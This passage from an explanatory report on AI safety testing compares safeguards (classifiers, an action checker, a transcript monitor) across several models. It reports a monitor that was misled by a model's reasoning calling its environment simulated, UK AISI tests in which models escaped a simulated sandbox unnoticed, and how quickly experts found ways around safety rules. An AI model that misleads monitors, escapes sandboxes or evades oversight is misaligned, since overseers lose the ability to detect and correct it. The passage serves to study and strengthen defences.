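More realistic test inputs help, but only partly. Petri's two methods roughly halved Claude models' stated awareness of being tested, and replayed user conversations are even closer to ordinary use. Neither approach protects against attackers, who choose their own inputs.

### Testing the defences instead of the inputs

A team can also list its defences and test each one. The list is short, and a good defence works against inputs that nobody predicted. Anthropic checked whether three of its existing safeguards would have stopped the first three incidents.

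| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block hacking requests | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Classifier that checks an agent's actions | Denies 66% of actions | Denies 55% | Denies 7% |
| Monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags about 50% | Flags the incident |

Anthropic doesn't use the first two in hacking tests because they would interrupt too many legitimate exercises. The 1% in the bottom row is the most worrying figure. The monitor read Mythos 5's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and treated that as true. When the researchers gave the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Defences can therefore also go untested under some conditions, such as when a model gives a persuasive but false account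 of what it is doing.

Models may also get better at avoiding a monitor. In UK AISI's tests, researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网. The model refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

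Testers can measure a defence against human attackers by the effort it takes to defeat it. UK AISI's experts needed minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules, but several hours for a later generation, which the UK government describes as a roughly 40-fold improvement. This measure is more suitable than the share of cells covered when an opponent is searching for weaknesses. However, it depends on the testers' skill, and an attacker with better tools may need much less time.

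The defence that failed in the September assessment, cutting the test environments off from the internet, was simpler than any of these. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if it had worked as intended. Engineers can check this isolation by trying to connect from inside the environment before the model starts, so the result doesn't depend on what the model infers about its surroundings.
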